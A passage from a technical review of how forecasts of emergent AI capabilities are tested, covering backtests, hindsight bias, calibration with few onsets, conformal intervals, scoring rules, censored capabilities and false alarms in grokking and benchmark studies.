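Forecasts looked much better within the digit task, where a method that combined several internal signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on held-out seeds, about 60% of the delay before grokking. Howe then fitted the forecasting methods on ordinary runs and tested them on runs with interventions, some of which fixed the overall size of the parameters. In this test, an alarm based on that size gave a median warning of zero steps. The combined method also failed, because it relied on signals that the interventions had disturbed. A simpler probe of what the network had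 learned still gave a warning of 4,400 to 16,400 steps.

Howe got a more reliable alarm by combining this probe with limits on parameter size from earlier research into why grokking happens. That alarm still gave 12,400 steps of warning under the same interventions. This suggests that alarms based on the mechanism transfer better than alarms based on fitted numbers, at least where researchers understand the mechanism.

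Another probe had a validated warning of 34,200 steps but failed on fresh runs. Howe found that it was mostly detecting the interventions, not the approach of grokking. If an intervention delays grokking and leaves a trace in the network, a probe that detects the trace will separate late runs from early ones in any held-out sample with the same mixture of runs, even if it can't predict which of two ordinary runs will grok first. Holding out every run with a given intervention can reveal this problem, which a random split can't.

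### When the fit includes models past the threshold

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, object that forecasts based on S-shaped curves usually use data from models already past the emergence threshold. Testing such a forecast can show that the method predicts how performance continues to rise, but not that it predicts when the rise starts. Their proposed method, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses only models below the threshold.

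Wu and Lo tested 56 models on multiple-choice questions. They scored each answer as −(1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct option as a share of the probability the model gives to all the options. They then sorted the questions by how well the models below the threshold did on them. On six emergent tasks, scores on easy questions tended to rise, fall and rise again as compute increased, while scores on hard questions fell and then rose. These invented scores show how the two patterns can add up to a flat line:

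| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| 2 | 46 | 4 | 25 |
| 3 | 44 | 6 | 25 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| 5 (largest) | 48 | 18 | 33 |

Hard questions often contain a trap. One MMLU question asks which way heat "doesn't flow". Models below the threshold gave the correct answer an average probability of 18%, the lowest of the four options, and gave 29% to an answer that would be right without the "doesn't". A model needs to understand a little physics to favor that wrong answer, so some improvement in ability can lower its score.

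If the average is flat, the trends for the groups of questions have to cancel out, whatever the cause, so the cancellation explains less than it seems to. The useful finding is that hard questions can start to improve before the average does. Plain accuracy mostly doesn't show this, because it stays near zero on the hardest questions.

Slice-and-Sandwich has four steps:

1. Sort the questions into easy, medium and hard groups, using only models below the threshold.
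2. Fit a fifth-degree polynomial to the scores on easy questions and a second-degree polynomial to the scores on hard ones, both against the logarithm of compute.
3. Extend the two curves past the threshold and average them.
4. Convert the average to accuracy with a straight line fitted to the same small models.

On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the coming rise, but an S-shaped curve did not. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve did reasonably well but missed the acceleration. On a test of analogies, accuracy was falling slightly before the threshold. Slice-and-Sandwich still predicted a rise, though it somewhat overestimated the size, while the S-shaped curve stayed flat.

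This is a stricter test than most, but hindsight still affects it. Wu and Lo found each threshold by looking at the full graph, including the larger models, and ended the fitting data there. The rise therefore always began just after the last fitted model, so a forecaster who predicted an immediate rise would have been right about the onset every time.

Moving the cutoff earlier is more informative. On MMLU, the fifth-degree curve failed when Wu and Lo moved the cutoff from 3.2 × 10²² FLOPs to about 2 × 10²². A third-degree curve still worked at the earlier cutoff, but it was too flat on questions in Persian at every cutoff they tried. A forecaster would therefore have had to know which degree to use on each task.

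The slicing in Slice-and-Sandwich can help only because the two groups are fitted with polynomials of different degrees. If the degrees were the same, averaging the two fitted curves would give exactly the curve you would get by averaging the groups' scores first. Wu and Lo chose the degrees after seeing the shape of each group's scores, and most of the higher degrees they tried gave poor forecasts. The method is promising, but it needs to be tested, with the degrees fixed in advance, on a task that no model can yet do.

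### Hindsight in the choice of tasks

Snell and colleagues tested their finetuning method on four benchmarks where they already knew that the larger OpenLLaMA models succeeded. This was sensible for a first test, since they needed an onset to compare with the forecast. But it meant that the test included no benchmark for which "never" was the correct forecast, and that every onset had to lie in the narrow range of losses those models covered.

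Comparing the forecasts with a crude guess shows how much the finetuning results help. The guess ignores those results and predicts each benchmark's onset as the average onset of the other three.

| Benchmark | Actual onset (loss) | Average of the other three | Error of the crude guess | Error of Snell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.814 | 1.881 | 0.067 | 0.041 |
| GSM8K | 1.984 | 1.825 | 0.159 | 0.022 |
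| CoLA | 1.833 | 1.875 | 0.042 | 0.064 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.827 | 1.877 | 0.050 | 0.003 |

The crude guess would have passed the 0.1-nat test on three of the four benchmarks, though no forecaster could have made it in advance, because it uses onsets that could be seen only in the larger models. The finetuning method's average error was 0.033 nats, against 0.080 for the crude guess, and it did far better on GSM8K, the one benchmark with an unusual onset. So the method does seem to add information, but most of its passes are weak evidence of that.

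The four benchmarks also helped shape the method. Snell and colleagues compared several versions of their equation on these tasks, and the version they favoured generally did best. They found that one choice, the number of examples used to represent an ordinary prompt, made little difference within a reasonable range. A new set of tasks would test the other choices more fairly.

### The true onset is an estimate

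Nobody observes an onset directly, so Snell and colleagues estimated the "true" onsets from the scores of all the 3-, 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. They fitted these scores with a line that starts flat and then slopes, and took the bend as the onset. They had used the same shape to make their forecasts.

If real scores rise gently at first, a bent line fitted to them will place the onset too late. Suppose scores leave the floor at a loss of 2.00 and then grow with the square of any further fall in loss. A bent line fitted to evenly spaced models down to a loss of 1.60 would put the onset at about 1.88, which is 0.12 nats late and more than the error allowed in the test. The forecast could be late by a similar amount and still look accurate, because it would be compared with an estimate that has the same error.

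The estimate also revealed some leakage, because three of the 3-billion-parameter versions used to forecast GSM8K were already past the onset. Snell and colleagues point out that nobody would have known this without the larger models, since all three scored below 3% and always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6%. They repeated the test without those versions and still got accurate forecasts, apart from one narrow miss, which makes leakage an unlikely explanation for the GSM8K result.

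### Many versions of one run

Snell and colleagues fitted their method to versions of a model saved during a single training run. They justify this by noting that models of different sizes do about equally well at the same loss, as Du and colleagues also found. That is a good reason to measure scale by loss, but the versions still aren't independent, because they share a seed and an order of training data. If that run was unusually slow to learn something, all its later versions will probably show the delay.

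If the errors in every pair of n observations have correlation r, the average of those observations is only as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)·r) independent observations. Twenty saved versions give about the same precision as four independent ones if the correlation is 0.2, and as two if it is 0.5. Intervals calculated as if all twenty were independent will be much too narrow.

The same problem affects the test data. All four benchmark forecasts came from one 3-billion-parameter run, and the larger models that checked them came from two more runs, so the benchmarks are not four separate tests. Training several small models with new seeds would show how much the forecasts depend on the run, and would take fairly little compute compared with training larger models.

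### When the frontier changes its trend

Forecasters can't run these tests on frontier models. Developers usually train each large model only once, so there are no runs with other seeds to hold out, and most capabilities of interest have no known precursor.

Training methods also keep changing. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models on combinations of model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so the factors may differ for frontier models. If data matters as much for those models, the main source of progress is also the change most likely to invalidate the relationship between loss and capability.

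A trend can pass a backtest and then fail, as happened with OpenAI's pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's internal record of the loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in the trend in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

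Suppose a forecaster at the time of the break expected a capability once the loss had fallen by another 0.08. That fall would take about three years and eight months on the old trend and about six months on the new one. No split of the earlier data could have revealed the error, because all of it followed the slower trend. By October 2026, a forecast from the old trend would have put the loss about 0.09 too high, which is as much as the loss fell in four years on that trend. OpenAI published the record only after the break, so this isn't a failure by any outside forecaster.

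Some of the break may come from the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that the figures don't correct for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have made the earlier trend look too flat. The change couldn't explain the steep fall two years later. Mowshowitz also notes that the held-out sample is small, but doubts that the shape of the graph is an artefact.

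LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary cause in *gw's Shortform*. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. If so, the steep trend partly reflects catching up and may not last. Forecasters who switch to the new trend could then make the opposite mistake and predict capabilities too early, and they have less than a year of data to check the trend against.

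#### Loss and capability came apart

Two general indexes of capability stayed on trend despite the break in loss. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that this happened because models differ in how well they use long outputs, such as extended reasoning, and pretraining loss doesn't measure that.

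Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that loss doesn't depend on this later stage. A loss-based method tested only on models without much reinforcement learning could therefore pass every held-out test and still fail to forecast when a model as capable as o3 would arrive.

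Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast the relationship between pretraining loss and capability changes. Among openly available reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined measure of benchmark results, rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores did (95% interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov isn't sure of, capabilities will appear at higher and higher losses, and a forecaster who assumes a fixed threshold will predict them too late.

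Trends also differ between companies. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress on ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. A curve fitted to OpenAI's models after their speed-up would have predicted too much progress from Anthropic for about a year. Holding out one company's models at a time would reveal this error, which pooling all the models could hide.

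### The case for backtests

The best argument for backtests is that no other test can compare many methods quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of trend on four measures of capability. Its backtest worked like the one by Pimpale and colleagues but added one observation at a time, and its main comparison used predictions six months ahead. Checking ten non-overlapping six-month predictions prospectively would take five years, and by then the methods might be obsolete.

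Fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures. The researchers then checked whether leaving out a few observations changed which curve predicted best. Several curves did almost as well, so they concluded that progress had accelerated but that they couldn't determine a growth rate. This uncertainty affects forecast dates because curves that are hard to tell apart at six months can diverge widely over five years.

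The winning method also depends on hindsight. One of the backtests starts with data up to January 2024, before the first reasoning models came out, when nobody could have known to draw a second line for them. The result is good evidence about what happened but weaker evidence that a forecaster could have predicted it.

Picking the method with the lowest backtest error from among many makes it look more accurate than it is, even without hindsight. Suppose eight methods all have a true typical error of 10 points, and luck moves each backtest result independently by about 2 points. The best of the eight will appear to have an error of about 7 points. Researchers can correct for this by choosing the method on one period and measuring its error on a later one, but frontier data are often too scarce to divide again.

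Backtests are more useful for rejecting methods than for approving them. Suppose five of 20 methods would work on next year's models, and an easy test passes 90% of the good methods and 60% of the bad ones. A third of the methods that pass are good, only slightly more than the original quarter, but only about 8% of those that fail are good. If a harder test still passes 90% of the good methods but only 20% of the bad ones, 60% of those that pass are good. Harder splits are therefore worth using even when they leave less data for fitting.

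### Testing the tests

We most need to know whether success in a backtest predicts success on new models. On two benchmarks, Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for January 2026 were only slightly less accurate than their backtest forecasts. This is encouraging, but it covers just one method.

Researchers could test whether backtests predict accuracy on future models by collecting a dozen methods, publishing each one's backtest error, freezing the methods and scoring them on the models released over the next two years. A rank correlation of 0.6 or more between the two sets of errors would be unlikely to arise by chance. If the correlation were close to zero, backtests would deserve little weight in choosing between methods, however carefully researchers had split the data.

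The tasks should include some that no current model can do, and someone other than the forecasters should choose them before anyone knows which ones models will learn to do. Otherwise the study would mostly test how well the methods predict further improvement on tasks that models have already started to learn. AI companies could probably finish such a study sooner than outsiders, because they train many models that they never release.

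## How to judge calibration when onsets are few

A forecaster who tests intervals on new onsets gets a hit rate, such as nine out of ten. But people who use the intervals in future need to know their true coverage, which is the share of onsets they would contain over many similar cases. When onsets are few, intervals with very different true coverage can produce the same hit rate.

If the true coverage were 78%, the chance that 15 independent intervals would all contain the onset would be 0.78 to the power of 15, or about 2.4%. That is close to 2.5%, the usual cut-off at each end of a 95% interval, so a score of 15 out of 15 only rules out coverage below about 78%. Extending the calculation to results with misses gives exact 95% intervals for Howe's four tests.

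| Test | Hits | True coverage compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds | 15 of 15 | 78% to 100% |
| First blind test | 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| Second blind test | 9 of 10 | 55% to 99.7% |
| Blind test of the proportional rule | 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |

The first three tests used intervals of the same width, and together those intervals contained 34 of 35 onsets, which is compatible with coverage of 85% to 99.9%. This is much better evidence. But pooling the tests assumes that coverage is the same for new seeds, a wider model and a different language, and the blind tests were meant to check that assumption.

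Howe's pass mark of seven out of ten was very lenient. A method with 70% true coverage would pass about 65% of the time, and one with 50% would still pass about 17% of the time. The actual scores are stronger evidence than the passes, because a method with 70% coverage would score 19 or more out of 20 less than 1% of the time.

Distinguishing 90% coverage from 80% takes about 70 independent onsets. With 70, a tester could reject the claim of 90% coverage if 12 or more onsets fell outside their intervals. This test would wrongly reject a method with 90% coverage about 4% of the time and correctly reject one with 80% coverage about 77% of the time. Distinguishing 90% from 85% takes about 250 onsets.

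Misses can be more informative than hits. Snell and colleagues' 90% intervals missed the onset on two of four benchmarks. If their true coverage were 90% and the benchmarks were independent, two or more misses would happen only about 5% of the time. A method with 87% coverage would have intervals that contain the onset on all of five independent benchmarks about half the time.

### What conformal intervals guarantee

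Howe set the width of the fixed rule's intervals with split-conformal prediction, which turns past errors into intervals without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. The version described by Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, works like this for onsets:

1. Choose a forecasting rule without using the calibration runs. Howe's rule puts onset 975 steps after the alarm.
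2. Apply the rule to n calibration runs and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply the desired coverage by n + 1 and round up to get a rank, k.
5. For each new run, extend the interval on both sides of the forecast by the kth smallest error.

With 15 calibration runs and a desired coverage of 90%, the rank is 0.9 × 16 = 14.4, which rounds up to 15. The largest of the 15 errors therefore sets the width of every interval, so one odd run can make them all too wide. With fewer than nine runs, the rank is higher than the number of errors, so the method can't produce a 90% interval.

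The guarantee needs the new run to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the runs could have come in any order with equal probability. If so, each of the 16 errors is equally likely to be the largest. The new run falls outside its interval only if its own error is the largest, which happens one time in 16, so the average coverage is about 94%. (Howe's 975 steps is also the median gap in all 30 runs. If that is where it came from, the rule wasn't strictly independent of the calibration runs, but with only one constant this should matter little.)

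This is an average over all the sets of 15 runs that a forecaster might have drawn. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the distribution of coverage for a single set. With 15 runs, the chance that true coverage is below some value c is at most c¹⁵, so there is at most a 21% chance that it is below 90% and a 3.5% chance that it is below 80%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) calls a serious shortfall of this kind "bad calibration" and notes that the standard guarantee doesn't limit how often it occurs. Marques calculated that a forecaster needs 90 calibration runs for a 90% chance that true coverage is within five percentage points of 90%, and 2,429 runs for the same chance of being within one point.

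The formula in that paper also gives the chance of each test score. If all 30 of Howe's runs were exchangeable, the largest error was equally likely to be in either half, so the rule had a 50% chance of scoring 15 out of 15 on the second half. The perfect score is about what we should expect from a method working as intended.

Changing the training recipe breaks exchangeability. Halving the learning rate would have reduced the coverage of Howe's fixed rule to nearly zero, and more calibration runs at the old learning rate wouldn't have helped. The conformal method doesn't guarantee coverage in a new language, although Howe describes the nine hits out of ten in one as exactly what the method promises. The result is instead evidence that the change of language happened not to matter. Frontier developers change their recipes with almost every model, so a conformal interval calibrated on past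 models isn't guaranteed to have the stated coverage for the next one.

### Scoring probabilities and whole distributions

For yes-or-no forecasts, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three AI models scored between 0.161 and 0.183 on 568 questions, while the combined forecast of users on the site Metaculus scored 0.084.

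An onset forecast often spreads its probability over many dates. The continuous ranked probability score handles this by applying the Brier formula at every date and adding up the results:

score = Σ (F(t) − o(t))²

Here F(t) is the forecast probability that onset has come by date t, and o(t) is 0 before the onset and 1 from then on. Suppose onset comes in May. With monthly dates, four forecasts would score as follows:

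| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| Certainly May | 0 |
| 25% for each month from March to June | 0.375 |
| An equal chance for each month of the year | 1.18 |
| Certainly March | 2 |

The score for a forecast of a single date is its error in months. The forecast spread over four months does better than the one spread over twelve because it is sharper, and better than the confident forecast of March because it gave May some probability. On average, forecasters get the best score by stating the probabilities they believe, as with the Brier score. Snell and colleagues estimated a full distribution for each onset, so this score would suit their method, but an average over four benchmarks would still be very uncertain.

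### The questions about OpenAI's risk levels

Three of the 2025 survey's yes-or-no questions about OpenAI's risk ratings got an answer. The threshold was "medium" for cybersecurity and model autonomy, and "high" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Epoch AI gives these median forecasts and answers:

| Question | Median probability | Answer | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
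| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| CBRN | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Yes | 0.1225 |

The average is 0.2575, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. That alone isn't enough to conclude that the respondents were badly calibrated or that they knew nothing useful about these risks.

Three questions are too few to show that. If the three probabilities were exactly right and the questions independent, the expected score would be 0.226, but the actual score would be worse than 0.25 about 40% of the time. All three answers would be "yes" about 12% of the time.

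The questions weren't independent either, since they were all about one company's models in one year. Suppose the year was equally likely to be fast or slow. In a fast year, the chances of "yes" were 95% for cybersecurity, 55% for CBRN and 95% for autonomy. In a slow year, they were 25%, 5% and 35%. These average out to the survey's 60%, 30% and 65%, but the chance of three yeses is now 25%, about twice the 12% it would be if the questions were independent. If the answers were as closely linked as those averages allow, it would be 30%. Three yeses are therefore little evidence against the forecasts.

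The score also depends heavily on one disputed answer. Binksmith and colleagues had expected the CBRN question to have no clear answer after OpenAI changed its categories. The news site Axios reported that OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 with a "high" rating, a month after warning about bioweapons risk. Without the question, the average score would have been 0.141, much better than 0.25. A copy of the question on Metaculus showed a probability of 10%, which scores 0.81 if the answer is yes and 0.01 if it is no.

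A few linked questions can reveal miscalibration if the forecasters were confident enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI's gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and chances of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to its results on three benchmarks. Those forecasts imply at most a 2.3% chance of all four outcomes, however closely they were linked. That is fairly strong evidence that the superforecasters were miscalibrated about AI. The survey's middling probabilities could not have provided evidence this strong.

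### Many benchmarks, one frontier

Benchmark onsets are linked in much the same way, because one new model or training method can raise scores on all the benchmarks at once.

A forecaster might give 90% intervals for the onset dates on ten benchmarks every year. In nine years out of ten, progress is steady and all ten intervals contain the onset. In the other year, a new training method makes models jump ahead and all ten intervals miss. Long-run coverage is exactly 90%, but the intervals in any one year all hit or all miss, so ten hits in a year are no more evidence of good calibration than one hit.

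The survey has the same problem on a larger scale. Respondents gave 906 valid 80% intervals on five benchmarks, company revenue and public concern about AI, and 77% of the intervals contained the outcome. If these were 906 independent forecasts, the true coverage would be between about 75% and 80%. But there were only seven outcomes, and treating the seven questions as the sample widens the range to 67% to 87%. Even that assumes the questions were independent.

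Independent training runs are better data, but what counts as one observation depends on the question. The ten runs in Howe's first blind test all used a wider model, so they are ten observations of how the rule works at that width, but only one of whether it works after a change of configuration. The fixed rule worked after both of the first two changes, which is consistent with a true success rate as low as 16%. It then failed when the learning rate was halved.

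Results can also share a source of error. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 71 quantitative results that forecasters might use, mostly benchmark scores. METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of them. The results came from 16 sources, but they were as concentrated as if they had come from 1.85 sources of equal size (the inverse of 0.542, the sum of each source's squared share). Costa selected this sample for a particular analysis, so the published evidence as a whole may be less concentrated. But if METR's tasks made every time horizon too long, all 52 results would be wrong in the same direction, and more results from those tasks wouldn't reveal the error.

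Even a new version of the same test can make a forecast look miscalibrated. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on two versions of its test, and estimated that a tenfold increase in time horizon on the old version corresponds to roughly a sixteenfold increase on the new one. A forecaster who correctly predicted tenfold growth on the old version would look much too cautious if judged on the new one. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the sixteenfold figure runs from about 10.5 to 25.

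### Capabilities that haven't appeared yet

At any given time, some forecasts are about capabilities that models have not yet gained. Leaving these forecasts out makes forecasters seem to predict onsets too late, but counting them all as misses would be just as wrong.

Engineers have the same problem when some of the machines in a study are still working at the end. *Predicting the Lifespan of Industrial Printheads with Survival Analysis* (2025) describes the standard solution, which is to treat a case as censored if its event hasn't been observed. The date of the event is then known only to be later than the last check. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this to the step at which AI agents end an episode, treating agents still going at step 20 as censored. Observed and censored cases both contribute to a survival curve, which estimates the share of cases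 in which the event hasn't happened by each date.

Suppose a forecaster has been tracking ten capabilities. Four appeared, after 3, 5, 8 and 14 months. The other six were still absent when last checked, after 4, 6, 10, 12, 16 and 18 months. To calculate the survival curve, the Kaplan–Meier method multiplies the previous estimate at each onset by the fraction of capabilities still under observation that did not appear then.

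| Month | Still absent and under observation | Onsets | Estimated share still absent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 79% |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 66% |
| 14 | 3 | 1 | 44% |

The estimated share first falls below half at month 14, so the estimated median wait is 14 months. The median wait for the four onsets that have happened is only 6.5 months. A forecast of 14 months for every capability would look far too long if we counted only those four, but about right if we also counted the pending ones.

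The method assumes that the reason a capability stops being tracked is unrelated to when it would have appeared. This assumption can easily fail. If researchers stop running a benchmark because models are making no progress on it, the capabilities that drop out will be the slow ones, and the curve will fall too fast. The curve's last step is also very uncertain, because only three capabilities are left by month 14.

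Some forecasts can be scored before the capability appears. If a forecast's interval ended in June and the capability is still absent in July, the forecast has missed. The continuous ranked probability score can also be added up over the dates that have passed, so a forecast that put a lot of probability on last year already scores worse. The forecaster has to fix the scoring date in advance, because otherwise they could pick a date that makes the forecast look good.

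Censored cases can also improve the forecasts. Snell and colleagues note that models scoring at chance still help fit their curve, because they show that onset hasn't happened yet at the loss values those models reached.

### Is the forecast better than quoting the past?

A simple alternative to Howe's rules is to quote the range of past onsets, from step 5,650 to step 7,400. With 30 past runs, a new run with the same settings has a two in 31 chance of being the earliest or latest, so the range has an average coverage of about 94%. Since this method doesn't require looking inside the model, the precursor has to make the interval narrower to be useful, and good coverage alone can't show that it does.

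The interval score combines width and coverage. For a 90% interval, it is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the onset falls outside the interval, so a miss of 50 steps is penalized as heavily as an extra 1,000 steps of width. The table gives the scores of the three forecasts for a typical run and for an invented run with slower training. In the typical run, the alarm comes at step 5,500 and the onset at step 6,475. In the slower run, they come at steps 12,000 and 14,200.

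| Forecast | Typical run | Slower training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 300 | 21,800 |
| Proportional rule | 1,375 | 3,000 |
| Range of past onsets | 1,750 | 137,750 |

On the typical run, all three intervals contain the onset, so the narrowest scores best. On the slower run, the fixed rule misses the onset by 1,075 steps and the proportional rule does much better. The score for the past range is a little unfair, because anyone watching the run would have abandoned that forecast after step 7,400.

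Which rule is better therefore depends on how likely the recipe is to change. If one run in 20 were like the slower one and the rest were typical, the average scores would be 1,375 for the fixed rule and about 1,456 for the proportional one. With more frequent changes, the proportional rule would be clearly better. The range of past onsets does have one advantage over both rules, since it's available before training starts.

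Simple baselines are hard to beat outside AI as well. In the 2022 tournament, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters did no better than assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still didn't beat the extended trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favours the baselines. Assuming no change would have done very badly on the 2025 survey's benchmarks, however. An onset forecaster should therefore report the score of at least one simple trend alongside their own.

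### From short questions to distant ones

Most scored forecasts look one to three years ahead and concern a clear event, but many of the forecasts people care about most are longer-range and vaguer. The AI Futures Project notes that respondents to the 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks and that their median date for human-level AI was 2030. It says this "would naively indicate" that the world is roughly on track for that date.

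Respondents who expected human-level AI later did about as well on the survey as those who expected it sooner, so we can't tell from the results who is right about 2030.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) raise several objections to relying on short-range records. They focus mainly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. No forecast of AGI has come due, so nobody has a record of forecasting it. Good calibration on a question like whether a model will pass 90% on a benchmark within a year may not carry over to one that is distant and loosely defined. AI researchers know the technology but usually aren't trained forecasters, while superforecasters are trained in forecasting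 but usually don't know the technology, and there is no evidence on how to weight the two groups. Forecasters also share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated.

The objection about definitions seems the most serious. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Companies would also have to adopt the machines, which could explain part of the gap, but 69 years is a very long time for adoption. Sarma and colleagues add that different wordings of the same definition can move estimates by 10 to 15 years. If estimates depend that much on wording, it isn't clear which distribution we would be checking for calibration.

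The review mostly points out that forecasting skill might not carry over from one kind of question to another. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were further off about AI's Olympiad result than experts in the relevant fields, who gave it an 8.6% chance. The superforecasters' calibration on world events didn't carry over in this case, even though the Olympiad question was well defined and not very distant.

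The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' short-range accuracy with their views on long-term risks, such as human extinction by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The accurate short-range forecasters disagreed about the long term in much the same way as everyone else, so we can't use their record to decide whose long-term view to adopt. They may still be better at long-range forecasting, since this comparison doesn't rule that out.

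The 2025 survey suggests that good calibration on one subject may not carry over to another, even when the forecasts are made over the same length of time. On the five benchmarks, the 80% intervals contained the outcome 81% of the time on average. For the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only 58% of the intervals contained the outcome, because revenue reached $30.4 billion while the median forecast was $16 billion. Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, which limits how wrong a forecast can be, but revenue has no upper limit. The comparison uses a single revenue figure, so it is only suggestive.

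It is still reasonable to give short-range records some weight. A forecaster whose one-year intervals are much too narrow probably won't do better at ten years, so a bad record is a good reason to doubt their long-range forecasts. A good record is weaker evidence, and it gets weaker the more a question differs from those already scored. It might justify trusting someone's two-year benchmark intervals, but not their probabilities for 2040.

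The next set of tournament questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. Those results will show whether the forecasters who were more accurate after three years are still more accurate after eight.

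## Whether forecasts raise false alarms when no capability appears

A tester can measure the coverage of an onset forecast only on runs in which the capability appears. In Howe's main set-up, the range of past onsets should contain about 94% of new ones. But someone using that range would also predict onset between steps 5,650 and 7,400 for a model that can never learn to copy. Researchers need negative runs, in which the capability never appears, to find out whether a method makes this mistake. The false-alarm rate is the share of these runs in which the method predicts an onset.

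### Systems chosen because they collapsed

Ecologists faced the problem of false alarms before AI researchers did. Lakes and animal populations sometimes collapse suddenly, and the variance and autocorrelation of their measurements (how closely each measurement resembles the one before it) are supposed to rise beforehand. Researchers often tested these signals on historical collapses.

*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed why this is misleading. Boettiger and Hastings simulated 1,000 populations in a constant environment, so nothing was pushing them towards collapse, but 266 still collapsed by chance. The two statistics were more likely to rise before those collapses than in a random sample of the simulations. A population that collapses by chance must first drift far from its normal size, and the drift raises both statistics. Other populations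 drift and recover, but a researcher who studies only collapses never sees them. Replicated experiments avoid this bias because the experimenter also keeps the runs without a collapse.

In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested warning methods on plankton measurements from real lakes, using 44 series that led up to an abrupt transition and 242 that did not. On monthly data, one machine-learning model had a 92% chance of recognising a coming transition but only a 20% chance of correctly classifying a series with no transition. At those rates, the full set would produce about 40 true alarms and 194 false ones. Testing only the series with transitions would have missed the false alarms. A version of the model trained on rescaled data had the opposite problem and missed 88% of the transitions.

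Tests of onset forecasts can have the same bias when researchers choose tasks they already know larger models can do, as Snell and colleagues did.

### Three kinds of negative run

Howe distinguishes three reasons why a capability might be missing from a run:

| Kind of negative run | Why the capability is missing | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|
| Budget-censored | Training stopped too soon | The capability may really have been on its way |
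| Structurally blocked | The network learned the wrong structure | False alarm |
| Manufactured | The experimenter removed something the capability needs | False alarm |

The first two kinds can occur in the same experiment. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, trained small networks on modular addition with an extra term that rewarded them for representing certain groups of examples alike. When each group contained sums with the same answer, 22 of 30 networks learned to solve new sums within 50,000 passes through the training data, compared with none of 20 when the groups were random. Some of the eight networks that failed with same-answer groups were still improving slowly at the end, and one had reached 28% accuracy on new sums. They had probably run out of time, whereas the random groups had pushed the other 20 networks towards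 memorising.

Howe doesn't count alarms in budget-censored runs against a method. That is reasonable if an alarm means that the model is on its way to the capability. But if an alarm means that onset will come by step 8,000, and training continues past that step without an onset, the forecast was wrong, even if the capability might have appeared later.

Training runs that use up their budget without gaining the capability are the easiest negative examples to collect but the least informative, because they might have gained it with more training. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) used every run that failed to grok within its budget as a negative control. Its warning measure separated these runs from the others 100 to 200 epochs before grokking, but it may only have separated runs that grok slowly from those that grok quickly.

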